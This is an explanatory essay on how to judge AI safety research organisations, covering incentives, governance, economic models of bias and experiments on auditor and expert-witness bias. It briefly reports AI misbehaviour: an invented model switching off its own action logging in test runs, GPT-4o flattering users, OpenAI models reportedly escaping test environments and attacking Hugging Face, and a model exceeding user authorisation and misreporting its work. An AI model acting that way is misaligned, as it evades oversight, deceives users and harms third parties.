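# Evaluating research organisations for safety work: incentives, culture and governance

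## Why judge the institution as well as the researcher

AI safety research is work meant to find, measure or reduce the harm that AI systems could do. Much of it happens at frontier companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable AI models. The rest happens at universities, government institutes and nonprofits that test other people's models. Governments, customers and other researchers rely on the results, as does anyone deciding which of these organisations to work for or fund. They need to know whether the researchers are honest and competent. They also need to know whether the organisation allows honest, competent work to be published and make a difference, because good researchers can work at one that doesn't.

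### One finding, followed through a company

Suppose a researcher at a frontier company is testing a model that goes on sale in a week. In 3 of 200 long hacking exercises, the model switches off the software that logs its actions. She is sincere and tells her manager the same afternoon. This researcher is invented, but the decision rules described below are real.

Someone now has to check the result. Three runs in 200 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 4.3% (95% confidence interval), but a bug in the test software could also have produced them. Finding out might take a few thousand more runs and a day or two from an engineer who knows the software, in a week when every team wants computing power for the launch. Her manager decides whether she gets any. If she gets none, the finding stays "preliminary", and people can set it aside without lying.

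If the check goes ahead and the behaviour is real, someone other than the researcher will probably write the passage that executives read. That person could accurately describe the same data as "the model disabled its own monitoring in 1.5% of runs" or "we saw rare cases of unexpected tool use", and executives would probably respond differently to each.

The next step is deciding whether to release the model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets out its procedure in a safety framework, a company's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff compile the evidence on safeguards into a report for an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision and can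 accept any remaining risk. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group. The board may reverse a decision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI began rewriting these rules in August 2026. The advisory group and the board's safety committee both still had a role in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from that November, which added a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

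For major releases, the 2025 framework commits OpenAI to publishing the scope of its testing and its reasons for going ahead, but the company may redact or summarise to protect intellectual property or safety. Employees can request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, within limits. So our researcher may well find out what happened to her finding, but she doesn't decide what the company publishes about it.

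The researcher controls only the first of these steps, investigating and reporting what she finds. She can push for the other steps, and any OpenAI employee may raise a concern about a breach of the framework, but somebody else has to act on it.

### Two real cases and a counterexample

Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the launch, some of the experts who test each new model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name the actual fault, which was sycophancy. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, generally looked good, and the small number of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI followed the users' response over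 the experts' concerns, completed the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

This case is less clear than the invented one. The testers had a hunch, the numbers were evidence against it, and a conscientious manager might have made the same choice. Still, the testers had done their part, and what happened next depended on how much weight other people gave their hunch.

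The New York Times reported a case from 2026 in a story that also ran as DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The story relies on unnamed staff and on messages the reporters saw, and it discloses that the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them. Nobody can say whether better monitoring would have prevented the break-out, but the employees could not order it themselves.

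Research findings do sometimes change a company's decisions. In September 2026, a few months after the emails, the same company, OpenAI, decided not to release its finished model GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on how it reported its work to them.

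### Three tests of a trustworthy setting

These stories differ in where the finding was blocked, so we use three separate tests. An organisation has *honest reporting* if it publishes or passes on findings as the researchers found them, including unwelcome ones. It has *freedom of inquiry* if researchers can choose important questions and get the staff, computing power and access to pursue them. Its research has an *effect on decisions* if findings can delay, change or stop what the organisation does.

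OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o was better on some of these criteria than on others. By its own account, it failed on effect on decisions, calling the launch "the wrong call". It did much better on honest reporting. Within about a week of the launch, it published an explanation that included the most embarrassing detail, that it had overridden its own testers. However, users had already encountered the fault, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet, and it chose what to include. Its record on freedom of inquiry falls somewhere in between. Its researchers were free to study related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, and were already doing so, but nobody had made that work part of the checks before a launch.

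The reverse can also happen. A company might cancel a release because of an alarming result but never publish the result, leaving its competitors to run into the same fault. That company would pass on effect but fail on reporting. The Astra decision is slightly like this. In the statement CBS News quoted, Jain named the faults but did not say how often they occurred or how OpenAI measured them.

### Four features to weigh

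Outsiders can rarely track what happens to a finding inside an organisation, and suppressed findings are hard to count. Outsiders can more often see the conditions that affect how the organisation handles findings. Four of these conditions matter most.

One is a financial stake, the money a person or organisation gains or loses depending on a finding or decision. If the researcher in the invented case owns shares in her company, and a delayed launch would lower the share price, she has a financial stake in her result. Her manager also has a financial stake in it.

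A stake like hers creates a conflict of interest. The standard definition comes from medicine, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written by a US Institute of Medicine committee in 2009. People or institutions have a conflict of interest when their situation makes it more likely that a secondary interest will unduly influence their professional judgement about a primary one. Here the primary interest would be the integrity of the research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends, and most are legitimate in themselves. People often use the term as an accusation, but it describes a person's situation, and the conflict exists whether or not it sways anybody. Saying "I would never let that influence me" therefore doesn't remove the conflict, and the committee noted that people can be influenced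 without being aware of it. Conflict-of-interest rules concentrate on money mainly because it is easier to measure than ambition or loyalty, and the committee did not think money was necessarily more corrupting.

The second feature, career incentives, concerns ambition. A researcher who spends three months establishing that a frightening result came from a software bug has done useful safety work, but she has nothing to show a promotion panel that gives credit for papers and product launches. Her colleagues will notice, and they may spend less time investigating the next odd result.

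Organisational culture means the shared habits and expectations that determine what people raise, ignore and reward. In July 2026 researchers at a security firm, Hacktron, told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. In a shared message channel, OpenAI's chief information security officer called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths to prove it, according to messages described by DT Next. The officer later apologised and OpenAI paid the firm $6,500. One irritable message is weak evidence about a whole company. But culture is made up of many small moments like this, and anyone reading that channel with a bug of their own to report would have had a fair idea of how their report might be received.

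The last feature is governance structure, the legal and internal rules that determine who can appoint, overrule or remove whom. At OpenAI, for example, executives appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews those executives' plans. The rules give little protection even to members who are willing to challenge the executives.

### What stated intentions are worth

Asking organisations what they are trying to do is quicker than evaluating them, but it does little to distinguish them because nearly all the answers are good. OpenAI says its mission is to make sure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". In November 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson said the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

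A statement like that is evidence of trustworthiness only to the extent that untrustworthy organisations are less likely to make it. Suppose that 95 in 100 trustworthy organisations would make it, and so would 90 in 100 untrustworthy ones. (The figures are made up, but it is hard to see why the second should be much lower, given that the statement is so easy to make.) A reader who began at even odds should then put the chance that the organisation is trustworthy at about 51%.

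Outsiders also cannot check whether a company's statements about safety are sincere. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that staff at the two companies feared executives would choose profits over safety. In response, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. An outsider must weigh the accounts of unnamed employees against the statements of press officers. Anthropic's spokesperson, replying to the same story, also said the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. That is better evidence than a promise, because a company gives something up when it delays.

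The medical committee argued that professional work involves so many small judgements that even a full review would seldom reveal the motives behind them, and that institutions' motives are even harder to discern than individuals'. It also argued that judging the decisions themselves is difficult, because most people affected by a decision lack the expertise, and those who have it may only be able to judge after the damage is done. This is close to the usual situation when a model is a week from release.

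Intentions belong to individuals, and individuals leave. Someone who stated an intention in an interview may be running another company two years later. Teams change too. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whichever account is right, an outsider who had trusted particular members of that team would have had to start again by finding out where they now worked.

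Researchers' intentions still matter. Governance depends on people to notice when a model seems slightly off, and those who have noticed chose that job and cared enough to raise an awkward concern shortly before a launch. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives had no assurance that doing so would help their careers. Intentions affect who applies for safety work, what those people refuse to put their names to, and whether they speak up inside the organisation or resign and speak publicly, like the former safety employee in Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards*. This is part of why people argue over whether safety researchers should join frontier companies at all. Executives' intentions matter too. When the rules give one executive the final say, that person's character matters a great deal, which is a reason to examine both the character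 and the rules.

### Four kinds of setting

The same tests and features apply to every employer of safety researchers, though their weaknesses differ. Frontier companies have the models, the computing power and the authority to stop a release, but they also have the largest financial stake in going ahead. Some, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, but these are still for-profit companies. Nonprofit evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models they do not sell, but they generally need a company's permission to access unreleased ones. Under its 2025 framework, for example, OpenAI brings in outside testers when it judges that a release warrants them and when they are "available and feasible". Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, answer to ministers with their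 own priorities instead of to investors.

Universities have a strong advantage in honest reporting because they offer tenure and have a tradition of publishing whatever one finds. Freedom of inquiry is harder for them to secure. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, note that industry produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that in 2021 Google spent about as much on DeepMind alone as the US government gave to all non-defence academic AI research, some $1.5 billion. Academics at poorer universities often study whatever a company's free service lets them see, and the company can withdraw it at any time. This imbalance affects which questions get answered, because corporate researchers tend to work on problems that arise before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, and give less attention to those that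 arise in use, such as bias. Universities ought to fill that gap, but they also depend on funders, and Chesterman and Loy point to recent experience in the United States, where research funding has been used to enforce ideological compliance.

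## Economic models of incentives, selection and nonprofit control

An organisation can produce biased research even when everyone in it is honest. Real cases rarely prove this, because someone can always suspect that a researcher slanted the results. Economists and philosophers therefore build models that specify what each person wants and knows, and assume that everyone is honest. If the research in the model is still biased, dishonesty can't be the cause.

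### Rewards for work that can be counted

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants several things from one worker but can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, teaching, test scores capture basic skills fairly well and curiosity hardly at all, so critics of bonuses based on test scores argued that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity.

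Pay in the model follows a straight line:

w = αx + β

Here w is the wage, β is a fixed salary, x is measured performance (effort on the measurable task, plus noise), and α is the strength of the reward, or how much pay rises with each extra unit of x. The worker decides how to divide her effort, and she cares about her pay, how burdensome the effort is, and the risk that noise adds to her income. The results depend mainly on two assumptions. The first is that an hour of work is equally burdensome whichever task she spends it on. The second is that she doesn't mind working up to a point, so on a flat salary she will still put in a normal week and divide it however her employer asks.

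When the bonus rate α on the measured task is zero, the worker has no reason to favour either task. When α is even slightly above zero, only hours on the measured task earn extra pay, so she moves all her hours to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay a flat salary, even if the worker is indifferent to risk.

Promotion at a research organisation works a bit like performance pay. Suppose a researcher divides 40 hours a week between producing visible results, such as papers and new tests, and checking existing results, which usually turns up nothing. The checking is hard to reward because a researcher who checks carefully will often report no errors, just like one who never checks. If 5% of projects contain a serious error and she would catch every one, she still has about a 60% chance of finding nothing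 in ten projects.

Suppose a researcher would spend 25 hours a week on results and 15 on checks if no promotion were at stake. Now suppose she could win a promotion worth $40,000 a year, and each weekly hour she moves from checks to the more visible work on results raises her chance of getting it by half a percentage point. Each hour she moves is then worth an extra $200 a year to her, and in the pure form of the model she moves all 15.

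That is too stark for someone who cares about checking. Suppose instead, with invented figures, that her first weekly hour of checking gives her satisfaction worth $1,500 a year, the second $750, the third $500 and so on ($1,500 divided by the number of the hour). Every weekly hour of visible work is worth $100 a year to her because she finds it interesting. Without the promotion, she checks for 15 hours a week, when the last hour of checking is worth the same to her as an hour of visible work. With the promotion, each weekly hour of visible work is worth $300 a year, so she stops checking after 5 hours. Her checking falls by two-thirds even though she values it as much as before.

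An employer can respond by weakening the reward or by splitting the job. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of two workers who put in different amounts of effort, the employer should give one the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the tasks that are easiest to measure, and offer strong rewards only to the second. A laboratory could do this by employing a team of checkers on flat pay who don't compete for promotion on papers. But Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledged that some tasks can't be separated, since a worker on piece rates can always work faster by taking less care. Similarly, a researcher writing up her own experiment decides how closely to examine it, however many checkers the laboratory employs.

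The weakest assumption is that the two kinds of work compete. If checking makes visible work easier, for example because a bug caught in week one saves a month of rerunning experiments, then rewarding results also encourages checking, and the best reward under the same equations is stronger. Both cases surely occur in AI laboratories, and no one can determine from the equations which is more common.

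This model also fits promotion less well than pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought it best suited to piece rates, commissions and similar pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. A promotion is a single prize, awarded after several years by people who know the candidate and may have noticed who does the checking. Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence came from other trades. Among electronics companies, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff, instead of using independent agents, was how hard it found measuring one person's sales. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit incentive pay. Companies do seem to weaken incentives when they care about something they can't measure, but this evidence doesn't show whether research organisations are as careful about promotion.

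### Funding that selects methods

The multitask model assumes that individuals respond to rewards. A selection effect is a bias that comes from who gets hired, funded or published, so it can arise even if no one responds to rewards or changes their mind.

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) uses an example from heart medicine. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which takes years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle counted irregular beats, which takes days or weeks, on the theory that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer heart attacks. Drug companies funded the researchers who counted beats. When Winkle noticed that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts.

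The researchers who kept their funding published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became the default, even for people without industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs sharply increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Morganroth had held the same views before the companies paid him, so he could truthfully have said that the money never influenced him.

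To rule out unconscious influence from funding, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 researchers whose judgement it could not affect. Each researcher chooses between treatment A (no drug), which truly succeeds 50% of the time, and treatment B (the drug), which truly succeeds 45% of the time. But each defines success slightly differently, so the treatments' apparent success rates vary slightly between researchers, and B looks better to some of them.

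In every round, each researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of the treatment they currently favour, then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule on their own results and their neighbours'. Occasionally a researcher leaves and is replaced by a newcomer, who copies the method of an existing researcher and is more likely to copy one who runs more trials. Industry then pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods make the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin.

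Nobody in the simulation lied or changed methods because of money. Even so, industry funding made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more spending made this worse. When all the researchers started with the same method, funding had no such effect, because industry had no different methods to choose between.

In a smaller example, ten laboratories study a harm that is real. Five use methods that detect it 60% of the time, and five use methods that detect it 20% of the time. If each runs ten studies, 40 of the 100 studies find the harm. If a funder then triples the output of the second five, they run 150 studies and find the harm in 30. The first five still find it in 30 of their 50, so the pooled detection rate falls from 40% to 30%. Anyone who counted studies would see 70% reporting no harm, even though no laboratory had changed its method.

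The problem gets worse in the next generation of laboratories. If new laboratories copy old ones in proportion to output, three-quarters of them will adopt the 20% method. After the whole field has turned over once, the pooled rate is 24% if the funding continues. If the funding stops, the rate stays at 30%, because most laboratories use the weaker method by then.

Independent funding doesn't automatically help. Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that funded the most productive researchers. When the agency counted industry-funded work, it made the research community less accurate, because it rewarded researchers whom industry had already rewarded. The community did significantly better when the agency ignored that work, though Holman and Bruner expected such a policy to be unpopular.

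A frontier company could do something similar with computing power or early access to a model, without intending to bias the results. It might favour tests that take two days over tests that take three months because the shorter ones fit its launch schedule. If it keeps inviting the evaluators who run quick tests, and those tests tend to miss problems that build slowly, the published record will look reassuring. The field as a whole can therefore have poor freedom of inquiry even when every evaluator reports honestly.

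Unlike real scientists, though, the simulated researchers take one another's data at face value and never ask why two laboratories disagree. In the heart-drug case, scientists eventually ran the trial that settled the matter, with several industry-funded researchers in leading roles. Selection misleads readers when they pool results without looking at how people got them. In the ten-laboratory example, a reader who sorted the studies by method would still find the same 60% and 20%.

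### Silence about bad results

An organisation can also mislead by publishing only some of its results, even if everything it publishes is true. Around 1980, economists studied how far this can go, and their first answer was optimistic. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, used an argument he credited to Sanford Grossman to analyse a salesman who knows things about his product that the buyer doesn't. The salesman can withhold facts but can't misstate them, perhaps because the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom proved that if the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters.

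Suppose that companies have tested their models for some dangerous behaviour, and that failure rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% are equally likely. Each company wants the public to believe its rate is low. If all of them kept quiet, the public would assume the average, 3%, so companies at 1% and 2% would rather publish. Once they do, the public assumes that a silent company's rate is 4%, the average of the remaining three, so the company at 3% publishes too. That raises the assumed rate to 4.5%, so the company at 4% publishes. Only the company at 5% has nothing to gain from publishing, and the public can infer its rate from its silence.

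As Harbaugh and To (2005) summarise it, even a firm with bad news must disclose it, to avoid the impression that it has worse. Economists call this unravelling. If a company is known to have run a test and could easily publish the result but hasn't, someone judging the company can reasonably guess that the result was bad.

The word "certainly" is important here. Milgrom assumed that the buyer could verify even a statement like "I have reported everything I know". He noted that one could drop this assumption by making the number of facts uncertain, but he left that case for others to study.

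The answer changes if half the companies never ran the test and outsiders can't tell which. With the same five failure rates, an untested model has an average rate of 3%. Companies at 1%, 2% and 3% still publish. The silent companies are now the untested ones and those at 4% and 5%, and their average rate is about 3.4%. A company at 4% therefore looks better if it says nothing, and the unravelling stops. Of every seven silent companies, five have no result to report and two are hiding a bad one. Outsiders will misjudge five companies if they assume all seven are hiding bad results, or two if they assume none are.

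Milgrom analysed a related problem, in which the buyer can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a wary buyer assumes that anything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. This inference works if the buyer knows how many facts the salesman had to choose from. Suppose a model's score on each safety test is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and its maker publishes five scores. Those scores should average about 50 if the maker ran only five tests, but about 93 if it ran 40 and published the best five. A reader who doesn't know how many tests the maker ran can't tell an excellent model from a mediocre one that was tested many times.

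Publishing a list of planned tests before anyone runs them may do more for honest reporting than publishing another page of results. OpenAI's 2025 commitment to publish the scope of its testing for major releases is useful because readers who know what the company tested can notice a missing result. The company's right to redact makes the commitment somewhat less useful, since readers can't tell whether OpenAI removed a passage because it would help an attacker or because it was embarrassing.

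Organisations may also stay silent because writing up a test properly can take weeks, whereas unravelling requires that publishing take almost no time or money. Silence from a three-person university team is therefore weaker evidence of bad news than silence from a company with a communications department.

### Nonprofits, and nonprofits with investors

Outsiders who can't see the quality of research might look for an organisation that gains little by cutting corners. This is the economic case for nonprofits, which the legal scholar Henry Hansmann made in 1980 under the name "contract failure" (recounted in Hwang and Lund, 2025, *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*). For example, a patient who arrives at a hospital in an emergency can't compare treatments or bargain over them. A nonprofit hospital can earn a profit but can't distribute it to the people who control it, so the patient has less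 reason to fear that they will skimp on care and keep the savings.

*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turned this into a model in which the founder may be entirely selfish. She chooses nonprofit or for-profit status, sells a product, collects the money, and only then decides how good to make it. No court can verify the quality, but buyers foresee what she will do and pay z − m(Q − q), where Q is a high benchmark quality, q is the quality they expect, z is the price they would pay for quality Q, and m is how much they value each unit of quality. Quality q costs c(q) to produce, and each unit by which it falls short of Q lowers her utility by b, through guilt or lost reputation.

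The owner of a for-profit firm keeps each dollar of profit as cash. The head of a nonprofit can enjoy it only through perks, such as a better office or longer holidays, and a dollar of perks is worth only d to her, where d is less than 1. Cutting quality saves the same money in both firms and costs the same guilt. But the saving is worth less to the head of the nonprofit, so she cuts less. Call the quality she delivers n, and the quality she would have delivered in a for-profit firm f. She chooses nonprofit status if

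(b + m)(n − f) − [c(n) − c(f)] > (1 − d)[z − m(Q − n) − c(n)]

The left side is the higher price and easier conscience she gets when buyers can count on better quality, minus the extra cost of production. The right side is what she loses by taking her profit as perks.

For example, let c(q) = q²/2, b = 1, d = ½, Q = 3 and m = 4. Quality is then 2 in a nonprofit and 1 in a for-profit. If z is 12, the left side is 3.5 and the right side is 3, so she founds a nonprofit purely out of self-interest. If z rises to 20 because the product has become more valuable, the left side stays at 3.5 but the right side rises to 7, so she founds a for-profit instead and her customers get the lower quality. Glaeser and Shleifer concluded more generally that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. The temptation to give up nonprofit status therefore grows with the potential profit, and they noted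 that the status reassures buyers only if the founder can't convert to a for-profit later and keep the proceeds.

Safety testing fits the theory well, because the people who rely on a test usually can't tell how hard the tester looked. Glaeser and Shleifer give a close parallel in a footnote. Diamond sellers are ordinary businesses, but the Gemological Institute of America, which certifies the stones, is a nonprofit, presumably in part to assure buyers that sellers can't easily corrupt it. Evaluators such as METR can make a similar argument, but it covers only the profit motive. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to see the next model has a reason to please that company, whether or not the evaluator is a nonprofit.

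A nonprofit's advantage in quality can shrink when it controls a company that has investors. A nonprofit can't sell shares in its own profits, and frontier AI costs far more than donors usually give, so founders who want both a mission and a lot of capital combine the two. In the model, the nonprofit delivers higher quality only because d, the value of a dollar of profit to the person who chooses the quality, is low. But investors receive cash, and so do executives and staff who own shares. Suppose, extending the example above, that the executive in charge can take half of each dollar of profit as cash and half as perks. A dollar is worth 75 cents to her, and she delivers quality of about 1.33, much closer to the for-profit's 1 than to the nonprofit's 2.

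The nonprofit's board may still hold no shares and be able to overrule her. But it has to notice the shortfall first, and the theory assumes that quality is hard to see, so the board now has the customer's problem. It has better access than a customer and can ask questions and dismiss people, so its control may be very useful. However, an outsider can no longer infer this from the word "nonprofit" and has to find out what the board knows and what it can do.

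Many such hybrids are commercially healthy. Hwang and Lund list Carlsberg, which a foundation controls, and Anthropic, because of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. They also cite a figure of more than 70% for foundation-controlled firms' share of Danish stock market value. They use these cases against Hansmann, since people can judge beer without a nonprofit to vouch for it. They argue instead that a shared purpose can direct and motivate managers in place of shareholders. That may well be true of a brewery, but a brewery's success is poor evidence that a foundation would halt a profitable product because of an unwelcome finding.

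Contract-failure theory is somewhat disputed even for pure nonprofits. Hansmann himself wrote, in reply to a critic, that contract failure is much weaker for nonprofits that sell services than for those that rely on donations. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and argues that comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers personally gain from cheating is the wrong method. Data won't easily settle the dispute because, as Glaeser and Shleifer admitted, economists often can't measure the quality that customers can't verify.

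A nonprofit also has to find some use for the money it can't pay to owners. Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, looked at hospitals, museums, universities and churches and found significant signs that elite workers had captured all four kinds of institution, although the institutions still carried out their basic missions reasonably well. In a research institute, capture might mean that senior staff study what they enjoy. This is a milder problem than hiding a dangerous result, but it leaves less money for dull, necessary checks.

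### How far a model can go

The example of the ten laboratories shows that research can be biased even when the researchers are honest. One such example is enough to refute the general claim that honest researchers produce unbiased research. Anyone defending an organisation's research therefore has to offer more than its researchers' honesty, such as how it chooses methods or whom it promotes.

The size of the effect depends on numbers the modeller picks. The fall in the pooled rate from 40% to 30% followed from the assumption that funding triples output. If funding raised output by a tenth instead, the same mechanism would lower the rate only to about 39%, and hardly anyone would notice or care. To learn which assumption is closer to the truth in a given field, someone has to count actual studies and record who paid for them and what they found.

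## Experiments on pay, loyalty and workplace culture

A count of studies can show that research paid for by one side tends to favour that side, but it can't easily show whether the cause is a selection effect or a change in the researchers' judgement. An experiment can distinguish the two, because if the experimenter randomly assigns people to working arrangements, the groups should be alike on average at the start, and a large difference at the end probably comes from the arrangement. The experiments below involve pollution auditors, expert witnesses and bankers.

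### Who pays the pollution auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays an outside firm, which visits three times a year, measures the factory's air emissions and wastewater, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

Under the system's rules, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the audits were unreliable (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories paid about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would cost about $800, so some auditors can't have been taking all the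 measurements.

The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and ran for two years. The researchers drew lots, and 233 factories moved to a new system while 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so the factory couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of about $900 that covered the work and left a small profit.
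- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks got $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter got $700.

Near the end, the colleges re-checked a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of these factories as over the legal limit for smoke and dust, but the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors had also placed 73% of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously good, while the colleges found only 19% there.

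Across all pollutants, 56% of the re-check readings were within the limit, compared with about 85% of the auditors' readings. The auditors therefore falsely reported roughly 29 readings in 100 as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by 23 points, or about 80%, to around 5 in 100.

More honest firms might have taken the new work, but that doesn't explain the result. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Within the same firm, a reading was 18 points less likely to show compliance if it came from a factory under the new system. (When the researchers compared these firms' readings with the re-checks, which covered far fewer factories, the difference pointed the same way but could have been chance.)

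Factories also responded to the new system by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary) lower than that of factories under the old system. This average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it. Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues traced this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. It seldom threatened to close factories that were slightly over the limit, but it took action that severe in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

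The trial can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every factory in the new system got the whole package and there were too few factories to test the parts separately. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered. But the researchers didn't choose that timing randomly, so something else could have changed at the new year. The parts also depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor on a generous flat fee could take the money and invent the readings. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. The trial is therefore good evidence that the package works, but it provides little evidence that a central pool of money would work by itself.

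### Experts who know which side they are on

In safety research, the more common worry is probably about people who are trying to be accurate, rather than people who knowingly fabricate results, as an auditor does when she invents a reading.

Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts got free training on two risk-assessment scales. Three weeks later, each met a lawyer for about 15 minutes before scoring sex offenders' files at $100 a file. The lawyer falsely told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. Only four participants guessed that he was lying.

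One scale, the Psychopathy Checklist, requires a lot of judgement, for example about whether an offender is superficially charming. On the three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. In research settings, two people scoring the same offender differ by no more than two points 92% of the time. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial would. The prosecution's expert gave a score more than six points higher in 29% of pairs, but ordinary disagreement should produce that in fewer than 3%.

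The largest effect reported in *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average expert on the prosecution's side scored the offender higher than about 80% of the experts on the defence's side. Results were weaker on the other scale, the Static-99R, which leaves less room for judgement, and the difference was statistically significant in only one of four cases.

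Earlier studies of real trials had found the same pattern, but the lawyers may have hired experts who already leaned their way. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) points out that random assignment rules out such selection as the explanation for the experiment's result. Outside the laboratory, an employer can select people who share its outlook and then shift their judgement further.

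Later experiments have had less clear results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, describe two studies that sent mock experts letters from the defence or the prosecution. Both studies used the same letters, but the experts took sides in only one. In Otzipka and Volbert's own experiment, 159 psychologists and psychology students read an ambiguous case of suspected child sexual abuse. Each was randomly assigned a letter and a record of a phone call from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court.

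The experts' ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.06), but the groups did differ in which evidence they called most important. On a scale from −1 (all of it helps the defence) to +1 (all of it helps the alleged victim), the defence's experts scored 0.19 lower than those working for the victim's lawyer. This result is borderline (p = 0.047), and the sample was smaller than the 206 people planned. Each letter also emphasised its own side's evidence, so the difference may reflect a one-sided briefing rather than loyalty.

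An employee at an AI company hears a one-sided briefing most days, so the result matters either way. Someone who checked only the numbers in her report would miss any bias in which transcripts she chose for the first page.

### Trying to be objective

Professionals often say they can correct for their own bias. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports that surveyed forensic evaluators named willpower and introspection as remedies and saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves. Murrie and Boccaccini sent their participants the scores so that each could compare themselves with the others. According to Pacific Standard, people in public jobs then suspected private practitioners of bias, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected veterans.

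Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people know when they are shading the truth. They compared the public statements and private judgements of people affiliated with an interested party. The private judgements leaned the same way as the public ones, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. If participants had knowingly shaded their public statements to please a client, their private judgements should have been more neutral, so the researchers concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments.

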